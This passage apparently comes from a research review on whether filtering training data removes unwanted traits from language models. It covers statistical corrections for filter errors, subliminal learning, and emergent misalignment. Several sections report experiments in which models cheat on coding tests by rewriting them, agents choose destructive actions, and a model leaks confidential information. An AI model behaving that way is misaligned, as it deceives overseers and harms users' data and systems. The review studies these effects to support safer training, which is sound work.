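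Edwards and colleagues describe a health study in East Africa in which 12 of the 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a validation study, the test had a recall of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity was measured on only 32 people without HIV.

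Suppose the researcher in the running example labels a random sample of 2,200 training examples and finds that about 22 are flattery. The corrected prevalence is 1%, with a standard error of 0.35 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 1.7%. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

The effect on behavior depends on the filter's recall, which can be estimated only from the 22 flattering examples. If the filter caught 20 of them, a 95% interval for recall runs from about 72% to 97%, and the 20-point drop implies a trait-removal effect of 21 to 28 points. If it caught 11, the implied effect is 29 to 69 points, and most of that range is impossible. These ranges don't include the noise in the 20-point drop itself.

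Ignoring this uncertainty can be very misleading. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. Intervals built from the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. Intervals built from corrected scores that also included the uncertainty in the error rates contained it about 95% of the time.

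*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use the same labels without estimating recall or specificity. The method averages the classifier's predictions over the whole dataset and subtracts their average error in the labeled sample. In the running example, the filter flags 2.88% of the data, and in a typical labeled sample it flags 1.88 percentage points more than the reference labels do, so the estimate is again 1%. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the classifier less weight when its predictions are poor.

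With 2,200 random labels, the standard formulas give these standard errors for the prevalence of flattery:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.35 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.31 |
| Reference labels alone, ignoring the filter | 0.21 |
| PPI++ | 0.18 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and it also does better here. Perhaps surprisingly, both methods do worse here than ignoring the filter and counting the flattery in the labeled sample. The filter makes about two wrong flags for each correct one, and estimating how many wrong flags to subtract adds more noise than the million extra examples remove.

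For rare traits, a Rogan-Gladen correction typically does worse than using the same number of human labels directly. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction does better, for a classifier with equal recall and specificity. If both are 90%, the trait has to be present in between 17% and 83% of the data. Even if both are 98%, it has to be present in at least 2.2%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied the use of a few true labels to correct one model's judgments of another's answers. They found that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

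The same mathematics applies to a filter that classifies fewer examples correctly than it would by deleting nothing. The filter in the running example classifies 97.9% correctly, compared with 99% for deleting nothing, and PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by only about 27%. With a filter that has 99% recall and 99.9% specificity, the reduction would be about 90%. Classifiers good enough to make labels nearly unnecessary also leave fewer errors to correct.

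Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs the labeled sample to resemble the full dataset, while Rogan-Gladen needs only recall and specificity to be the same in both. Rogan-Gladen therefore still works if the trait is more common in the sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in a test of shifting prevalence. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method, which is usually more precise, was off by as much as 14. This is only partly reassuring for filters, because recall can also change from one dataset to another.

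*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers oversample some examples as long as they know each example's chance of selection. Suppose they label one in 20 flagged examples and one in 500 of the rest. In the sample, each flagged example then stands for 20, and each piece of flattery the filter missed stands for 500. The method is valid however biased the classifier is, but every example must have some chance of selection, so researchers can't label only what the filter flagged.

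The labels should also be new. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for inference. A researcher who tunes a filter's prompt on 100 labeled documents, as Rosser and Lee did, can't use those documents to estimate the filter's errors, because it will probably make fewer errors on them than on others.

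Correcting for labeling errors can also make tests miss real effects. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) ran 2,361 hypothesis tests on text that language models had labeled. Correction methods brought false discoveries back to the intended rate, but they raised, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real effects that the tests missed. That tradeoff seems acceptable for supporting a claim that a trait causes a behavior, but it is worse for a safety team that mainly wants to avoid overlooking a dangerous kind of data.

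### When error rates are known only within a range

Often nobody has a good validation sample, or the reference labels are in doubt. A researcher may then be willing to give a range for recall, such as 60% to 95%, but not a single figure. Economists handle such cases with *partial identification*, which Charles Manski developed from around 1990. They report every answer that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. Francesca Molinari extended this to misclassified data in 2008, using limits on the error rates to derive limits on the quantity of interest.

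For prevalence, suppose recall is between 80% and 95% and specificity is between 97.5% and 98.5%. The flagged share of 2.88% then implies that between 0.4% and 1.8% of the data are flattery. For the effect on behavior, the range depends on which assumptions the researcher accepts. With flattery falling from 40% to 20%, and ignoring noise in those two figures, the possibilities include:

| Assumptions | Drop from complete removal, in points |
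| --- | --- |
| More flattery in the data never makes the model flatter less; wrong removals do nothing | 20 to 40 |
| Behavior is linear in prevalence; recall is 60–95%; wrong removals do nothing | 21 to 34 |
| Behavior is linear in prevalence; recall is exactly 90%; wrong removals do nothing | 22 |
| Behavior is linear in prevalence; recall is 60–95%; wrong removals changed flattery by between −8 and +2 points | 13 to 37 |

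Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. The single figure of 22 illustrates this, because it looks the most precise but requires the reader to accept the most. The last row is probably the most honest of the four results to report, and it still supports the useful conclusion that flattering examples account for a good part of the behavior.

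*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses known limits on the judge's error rates to constrain a maximum-likelihood estimate. This gives a single answer, the values within those limits that make the observed data most probable.

Some values within a range may be more plausible than others. Epidemiologists account for this with *quantitative bias analysis*, which assigns a probability distribution to each unknown, draws values many times and recalculates the corrected effect for each draw. If every value in the last row's ranges is equally likely, the median drop is 22 points and 95% of the draws fall between 14 and 33. Van Smeden and colleagues advise caution in claiming even which direction a measurement error shifts a result without a correction or an analysis of this kind.

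The result depends on the distributions, which are guesses here. The range for the effect of the wrong removals matters most. If it extended to −20 points, losing the wrongly deleted examples could explain the whole drop, and the possible effects of removing flattery would include zero. More labels would narrow the range for recall but wouldn't rule out this explanation. Testing it would require training a model without those examples.

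## The view that the behavior does not come from examples a classifier could flag

Correcting for a filter's errors only helps if the examples it missed help cause the behavior. Suppose a developer deletes every flattering reply from the training data, and nothing else, and the retrained model flatters as much as before. Better recall could not have changed that result. Some researchers suspect that many filtering experiments fail because the behavior comes from something other than the examples being filtered.

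This view has two versions. In the first, the model learns to flatter during the filtered stage of training, but from examples in which a careful reader would find no flattery. In the second, the model could already flatter before that stage, and almost any training on conversations leads it to do so. Either way, B(P) is close to B(D), so the trait-removal effect is near zero even though the behavior is strong. A developer who believes the first version should get that stage's data from a different source, while one who believes the second should look at an earlier stage of training.

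### Subliminal learning

The best-known evidence for the first version is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher gives a language model, the "teacher", a system prompt (standing instructions) that says it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher throws away any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, and fine-tunes a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it may name the cat as its favorite animal more often than before.

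*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the original results, in which students trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Teachers with broadly harmful behavior also passed on that behavior through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. A rule that keeps only digits and separators has practically perfect recall for text about owls, so missed examples cannot explain the effect.

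Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It applies when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough step of training on anything the teacher generates moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the text is about.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A training step of size η that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and δ is

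δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. The input affects the size of the overlap but not its sign, so training on the teacher's numbers never pushes the student away from the teacher. In the owl experiment, a prompt made the teacher love owls and its parameters stayed the same, so the theorem covers that case only by analogy.

The argument guarantees nothing if the student starts from different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models. For about a year, subliminal learning therefore seemed to be a problem only for closely related models. As late as September 2026, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues gave this as their reason for using the same base model as teacher and student in the main experiments of *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*.

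*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) found that transfer can also occur between different models. It trained many small models on number sequences and counted transfer when a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, transfer occurred in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, it occurred in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between two model families with different architectures, it occurred in 14% of runs. These effects between different models are clearly distinguishable from chance, but mostly small. When students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its text, sharing a base model gave no consistent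 advantage.

Nief and colleagues are more skeptical of the phenomenon. They attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* disputes the attribution to LoRA, having found transfer in a small model trained without it. Yanagisawa and colleagues found uneven results across five models. Training on numbers raised the probability of the target animal by 9.1 points on average in one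 7-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered it in a smaller model from the same family.

Subliminal learning shows that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible sign of it. That doesn't mean filters usually fail this way, since the effect requires training data written by a model that already has the trait, and is strongest when that model is closely related to the one being trained. But these conditions can arise in ordinary training, for example if a company trains its next chatbot on replies written by its current one. If the current chatbot flatters users, deleting its flattering replies would leave thousands of others that could still pass on the trait.

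### Paraphrases and agents

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each. Copies trained on paraphrases from the model told it loved dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than copies trained on paraphrases from a model with no favorite animal. The same comparison showed an increase of 11 points for eagles and only two or three points for wolves and elephants, while the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

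The researchers also had the dolphin-lover paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as the claim that they are vicious bullies. Its students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. A classifier for praise of dolphins should not flag this data, and a researcher might even add it to the training set to offset such praise. No human checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning of the insults, so some subtle softening may remain, but a third model that checked for softened or reversed insults rejected only 1–2% of the accepted paraphrases.

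*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, from April 2026, tests the transfer of actions rather than preferences. It uses agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. A teacher trained on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories. A keyword filter dropped every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe". Students trained on the remaining plans then faced ambiguous tasks, such as an account with unusual login activity. They chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model and 6.9% for students of a control teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions.

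After the second, model-based filter removed a single plan, the average rate of destructive choices rose to 41.8% instead of falling. This is limited evidence, because the three original training runs had given 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and the increase in the 8.8% run accounts for the entire change in the average. The second filter had also been tested on only eight plans. It caught all five destructive ones, but with so few examples, a 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 48%.

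Other results in the paper are better evidence against missed examples as the cause. In a version where the tools actually ran, students of the destructive teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of the control teacher and 6.4% for the original model. The actions in the plans were also ranked by how consequential they were, and the destructive teacher's plans were milder than the control teacher's. A student that only copied the visible actions should therefore have become more cautious.

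*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) provides similar evidence from longer agent records. Dixit had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent at work, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. For a second version of the data, Gemini removed the harmful steps and left the rest of each record in place. For a third, it wrote harmless records from the start. Dixit fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and tested how often each resulting model leaked confidential information in a fictional scenario.

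| Training data | Leaked information |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference to the leak rate, but never asking Gemini to write them cut it by about nine points. The problem seems to have started when Gemini wrote the records under instructions to include harm, and to have affected the harmless steps as well. The effect was narrow, since blackmail stayed below 3% for every model and tests for scheming found none. Dixit fine-tuned only one base model, ran each of the main tests with a single prompt, and could not tell whether the effect came from the wording of the steps or their order.

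### Signals in the dataset as a whole

Such data may look clean only because a filter judges one example at a time. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests this with number sequences from a teacher model that prefers a particular animal. It counts how often the teacher used each number, then builds new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removes any pattern in their order. The new sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in one small model family and 5–36% in another. A classifier that reads these sequences one at a time would find nothing suspicious in any of them.

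Filtering can itself create a signal of this sort. In the agent study, the keyword filter dropped between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, depending on the run, and almost none of the control teachers'. For some tasks, it left no plans. The student may have learned something from which tasks were missing. The evidence for this is weak, because the filter kept most of the larger models' plans and those models still passed on the behavior. But a filter could alter the behavior this way even if every decision it made was correct.

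In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked directly for the signal that carries a bias through filtered data. Their datasets contained answers from models biased toward a subject such as Catholicism or the UK, and a filter had removed all explicit mentions of that subject. Earlier work had found that such data could pass a bias from one model family to another, and that no tested filter reliably stopped it. Jürß and Liò converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question. They averaged these differences over the whole dataset and looked up the 20 closest terms in a large vocabulary.

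When the unbiased answers came from a clean copy of the same teacher, these 20 terms included one related to the true bias 97% of the time, and one related to any given wrong bias 7% of the time. When the unbiased answers came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. So the bias was detectable when it was present throughout the dataset, but Jürß and Liò did not test datasets in which only some of the answers came from a biased model. The method also cannot identify which examples to delete.

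Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the trained models instead. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tune the same base model on each, and record the change in its parameters. The skills needed vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should leave much the same mark every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes across datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree. A researcher can then exaggerate this direction to see what the trait is, or subtract it. In tests on animal preferences this worked without anyone telling the method which animal to look for. The formula always returns some direction, though, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so someone still has to check what it does to the model.

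Yanagisawa and colleagues penalize the student, mainly early in training, for departing from the original model's predictions, without trying to find the trait. When students learned from a biased teacher's solutions to math problems, the penalty reduced the average increase in the target animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement at math. Rewording the prompts in the biased data was less reliable. For a developer who only wants a model without the trait, methods like these may be more promising than a better classifier.

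### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

A 2025 experiment on programming tasks resembles other cases of a trait passing through clean data, but the effect depended on whether the training data included the original system prompt. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then kept only the honest solutions. A language model labeled the solutions, and a manual check caught two or three cheats it had missed. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions without the system prompt, it cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they left the system prompt in the training data, fine-tuning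 on the model's honest solutions reduced cheating.

The dispute is about the reasoning that came before each solution, which stayed in the training data. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. In some, the model considered writing a workaround and then decided against it. Critics objected that this data is not clean, since it teaches a model to think about cheating even if it never shows a cheat. The researchers largely agreed that the reasoning was responsible. When they trained other OpenAI models on the same data, cheating increased in one and decreased in two that already cheated a lot, but every model cheated more than it did after training with the system prompt left in. A purely subliminal effect should mostly have disappeared when the data was used on a different base model.

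The labels were accurate about the answers but did not cover the reasoning. With a rubric that covered whether the model was considering a cheat, the filter could have flagged many of these examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a filter can target the wrong trait than that no filter could have detected the cause. Training on the solutions alone, with the reasoning deleted, would be a good test of whether anything else in the data mattered.

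### Seven behaviors in OLMo

For the second version of the argument, that the behavior was there all along, the main evidence is the experiment by Rosser and Lee. They used OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and chose seven behaviors that became more common when it learned to act as an assistant:

- using bold text and similar formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
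- leaning liberal on political questions;
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

To keep costs down, they trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 conversations, 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset. They scored every conversation for its likely contribution to each behavior, using a language model with a rubric, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and methods that estimate influence from activations or gradients.

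Refusal was the only behavior for which deleting the top-scoring 10% or 25% of the data reliably worked better than deleting data at random. The result for validating feelings is especially odd. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% of the data that scored highest for this behavior did not make the model use such phrases any less.

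Rosser and Lee also removed every double asterisk, the code for bold text, from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This result is hard to attribute to classifier error, because a text search finds every double asterisk. Headings and lists presumably stayed in the data, however, and might have been enough to suggest a formatted style.

Rosser and Lee then trained OLMo on coding problems alone. The resulting model presented both sides, leaned liberal and showed most of the other behaviors, although few coding problems can have involved politics. It used bold text and validated users' feelings less often than the model trained on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase. When they added the conversations with the highest refusal scores to the coding data, refusal came back, which is good evidence that those conversations cause it.

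Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviors. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint signals spread over all the data, much as in subliminal learning. Or OLMo may have learned them earlier, as parts of an "assistant" character that almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. Rosser and Lee lean toward the second explanation. Before fine-tuning, OLMo goes through a stage called mid-training on 100 billion tokens of math, code, instructions and worked reasoning, including an earlier dataset of assistant conversations that its developers later reused for fine-tuning.

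Two further results fit this explanation. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the model Rosser and Lee fine-tuned. When they counted only usable answers, the difference between the two models shrank for all seven behaviors and disappeared for some. It remained for bold text, validated feelings and refusal, the three behaviors that coding data had reproduced least well. Rosser and Lee also repeated the filtering for two behaviors on a version of OLMo from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, particularly for validated feelings, as expected if mid-training had taught some of the behavior.

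This evidence does not rule out the first explanation, and validating feelings fits neither explanation very well. Fine-tuning apparently taught that behavior, but deleting the obvious examples did not remove it. The short fine-tuning run is another reason for caution, since a full run uses a hundred times as much data and may teach things that a short one only brings out.

### Where filtering does work

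Filtering also affects behaviors other than refusal. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which cheats can be identified without guessing. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A cheat is any solution that passes the test in the model's files but fails a hidden check against the original problem.

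OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 15,599 solutions that passed the visible test, of which about 190 (1.2%) were cheats. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned other models on these solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the visible test. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions first, it ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning and kept the rest of the process the same, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

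So the behavior did come from examples that a classifier could flag. This doesn't contradict the subliminal learning results, which came from different circumstances. In the agent studies and the 2025 coding experiment, a prompt or prior training had pushed the teacher toward the bad behavior in everything it wrote. Here, nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, and it cheated only occasionally, when it couldn't find a solution. The student also came from another model family.

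O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of pretraining data, have suggested instead that filtering works better for knowledge than for propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. This is plausible because a model can hardly work out an obscure laboratory protocol from text that never mentions it, while almost any conversation shows some way of treating the user. Most of the OLMo results fit this suggestion, but filtering also reduced refusal and cheating, which are both propensities. It may matter more whether a trait is confined to a small number of distinctive examples, as facts often are and a tone of voice usually is not.

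### What known-correct labels can settle

When filtering ordinary data doesn't reduce a behavior, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the filter missed the examples that cause the behavior or there were none to find. Correcting for the filter's recall doesn't help, because a measured effect of zero stays zero after the correction. Researchers can separate the two explanations if they know for certain which examples have the trait, either because a program can check, as in *Countdown-Code*, or because they added the examples themselves.

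They can then assemble P, the dataset a perfect filter would leave, and train a model on it. It also helps to have a comparison dataset for the same tasks from a source without the trait. If the model trained on the full data shows the behavior strongly, the other two models indicate why:

| Trained on P | Trained on data from a clean source | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | The examples with the trait |
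| Strong | Weak | Other examples from the same source |
| Strong | Strong | Earlier training, or fine-tuning of almost any kind |

*Countdown-Code* belongs in the first row, although it used a model with no fine-tuning as its comparison. Dixit's results fall between the second and third rows. Removing the harmful steps reduced the 20-point rise in leaks by 0.3 points. Switching to records that were harmless from the start reduced it by another 9, and the remaining 11 points appeared even with those records. Dixit used Gemini to label the steps instead of an exact check, so the filter may have missed some harmful ones, but they would have to be very influential to explain why removing the others did almost nothing.

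A researcher who knows the correct labels can also run the real filter on the same data and compare the resulting model with the one trained on P. The difference, B(R) − B(P), is the effect of the filter's mistakes, which normally can't be measured. Rosser and Lee used this kind of test to confirm that their language-model judge could remove a behavior caused by risky financial advice they had mixed into harmless chat. A badly broken judge is therefore an unlikely explanation for the OLMo results. The test is weaker evidence about how many faint examples the judge missed there, because risky financial advice is much easier to spot than a slightly deferential answer to a coding question.

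## How behavior depends on the examples left behind

Suppose a filter misses 1,000 of the 10,000 flattering examples in a dataset. Whether that matters depends on how much flattery a model learns from 1,000 examples compared with 10,000. Researchers have to measure this by training models on different numbers of flattering examples, because labeling the data doesn't show how much a model learns from them. The results form what toxicologists call a dose-response curve.

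In the notation used earlier, the missed examples contribute B(M) − B(P). False negatives have little effect if this difference is small, but if it is large, even a filter with excellent recall can leave the behavior almost unchanged.

### Three possible curves

Suppose a model trained on all 10,000 flattering examples flatters in 40% of test conversations, a model trained on none of them never flatters, and wrong removals do nothing. Let n be the number of flattering examples left in the data. Several curves fit these endpoints, including:

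- *linear*, where the flattery rate is 40% × n / 10,000;
- *threshold*, where the model flatters in 40% of conversations if n is above 2,000, and never otherwise;
- *early saturation*, where the rate is 40% × (1 − e^(−n/500)), so that each example teaches less than the one before and the first 1,000 teach most of the behavior.

The flattery that remains after filtering is then:

| Recall | Examples left | Linear | Threshold | Early saturation |
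| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.4% | 0% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.04% | 0% | 0.8% |

A filter with 90% recall lowers flattery by 36 points on the linear curve, by the full 40 on the threshold curve, and by only about 5 on the saturation curve. On the saturation curve, the linear correction described earlier would raise the estimate from 5 points to 6, but removing every example would actually lower flattery by 40.

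The threshold and saturation curves both have a flat part and a steep part, and a filter works if it removes enough examples to cross the steep part. A filter with 50% recall doesn't change the behavior on either curve, so the researcher can't tell whether a somewhat better filter would eliminate the behavior or do almost nothing.

It also matters whether a model responds to the number of trait examples or to their share of the data. If a developer doubles the dataset but keeps the same filter, twice as many flattering examples get through, but their share of the retained set stays the same. If the model responds to the number, a given recall becomes less useful as datasets grow.

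### Spanish in a bilingual model

The best-controlled evidence on missed examples comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). They used a language model to translate a large collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, then tried to train a 64-million-parameter model that knew only English. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set the filter's error rates. For example, they left 1% of the Spanish stories in the data to imitate a filter with 99% recall.

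The model trained on perfectly filtered data had a high loss on Spanish text, meaning it predicted the text poorly, as expected. The loss dropped quickly when even a small fraction of the Spanish stories stayed in the training data. Even when the filter removed 99% of the Spanish stories, the resulting model predicted Spanish better than the perfectly filtered one.

This looks like early saturation, but even a filter with high recall leaves a lot of Spanish, because Spanish made up about 61% of the original data (718 million tokens, against 466 million in English). A filter that catches 99% of it leaves about 7 million Spanish tokens, or 1.5% of the retained set. That is a larger share than flattery had in the running example before any filtering. With 90% recall, Spanish would still be 13% of the retained set. So the experiment shows that a small model learns some Spanish from data that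 is 1.5% Spanish, which is less alarming than saying 99% recall is not enough.

Loss is also a very sensitive measure. A model that has learned a few common Spanish words will predict Spanish text noticeably better, long before it can write a story. A curve that rises early when measured by loss might therefore look more like a threshold if the test were a conversation in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that loss may not reflect performance on actual tasks.

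Their main aim was to test an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking. This method keeps the flagged examples in the training data but lets them change only a small, dedicated set of the model's parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. Spanish stories that the classifier misses can change any parameter, but they mostly change the dedicated ones too.

To measure how much Spanish the masked model had learned, the researchers compared it with ordinary models trained on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the masked model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filtered model would have trained on all 144 million missed tokens in the ordinary way.

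In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues vary the classifier's true positive rate (recall) and false positive rate together and compare masking with filtering at each combination. Masking generally removed more Spanish unless recall was perfect, and its advantage was especially large when recall was between 40% and 80%. But the masked models were usually somewhat worse at English, especially when the classifier was accurate. The appendix reports only differences between the two methods, so readers can't tell from it how much Spanish a filtered model knows at, say, 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

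A second experiment used a real classifier with its natural errors. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia after removing the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labels as biology, about 3.7% of the text. Plenty of biology must have remained in articles on medicine and chemistry. Even so, the filtered model predicted biology articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 5% of the computing power. When the researchers also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, that figure fell only to about 4%.

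The imperfect filter achieved most of the possible benefit on this measure. Shilov and colleagues are wary of this conclusion because a much larger model might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses.

### Risky financial advice

Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, mentioned earlier as a check on their methods, also provides several data points on how behavior depends on the examples left behind. Fine-tuning on such advice can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model gives harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to finance. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. For each filtering method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model, and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions.

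GPT-4o judged the answers using an established test. Under the scoring rule described in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

| Method | Recall | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
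| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 0% |

EK-FAC is the gradient-based method from the OLMo experiment, and the probe is the small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The activation method measures how fine-tuning changed that activity on each example, and prioritizes examples where the change is similar to the change on questions that bring out the behavior.

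The judge missed 163 risky examples, or 2.7% of the retained set, and the model trained on that set gave no misaligned answers. If misalignment were proportional to the share of risky advice, about 1% of answers, or roughly eight out of 800, would have been misaligned. The probe left a retained set that was 24% risky advice. The same calculation predicts 8.8% misaligned answers for that set, but the observed rate was 2.65%. Both results suggest that the effect of risky advice is closer to a threshold than to early saturation.

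The scoring rule may be responsible for some of this, because it can make a gradual change in the model look like a threshold in the results. If a model's typical answer falls from an alignment score of 95 to 60, the share of answers scoring below 30 may not change.

EK-FAC caught 191 more of the risky examples than the activation method, yet the model trained on its filtered data gave about twice as many misaligned answers. This should not have happened if every risky example contributed equally. If misaligned answers increase linearly with the influence of the risky examples left in the data, each example that EK-FAC missed would need about 2.2 times the influence of each one that the activation method missed.

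Some risky examples probably influence a model more than others. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. Depending on the dataset, the bad half contained odd opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Examples with the same "misaligned" label differed in strength, and the stronger ones produced models with higher scores for the unwanted trait. A method that finds the strongest examples can therefore work better than one that finds a larger number of bad examples.

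EK-FAC is supposed to find the most influential examples, so its poor result needs a further explanation. It approximates a quantity called an influence function, which for a training example z is

influence(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, φ for the behavior of interest, L for the training loss and H for the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The formula estimates how the behavior would change if a researcher slightly changed the weight of one example and kept all the others. Deleting thousands of examples at once is a much bigger change. If many examples teach the model the same thing, each may appear unimportant because the others would make up for its removal.

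Kowal and colleagues report that influence scores calculated from particular test answers tend to rank training examples with similar wording above those with similar meaning. Filtering worked better on all four datasets when they instead calculated influence on an internal direction associated with being "evil".

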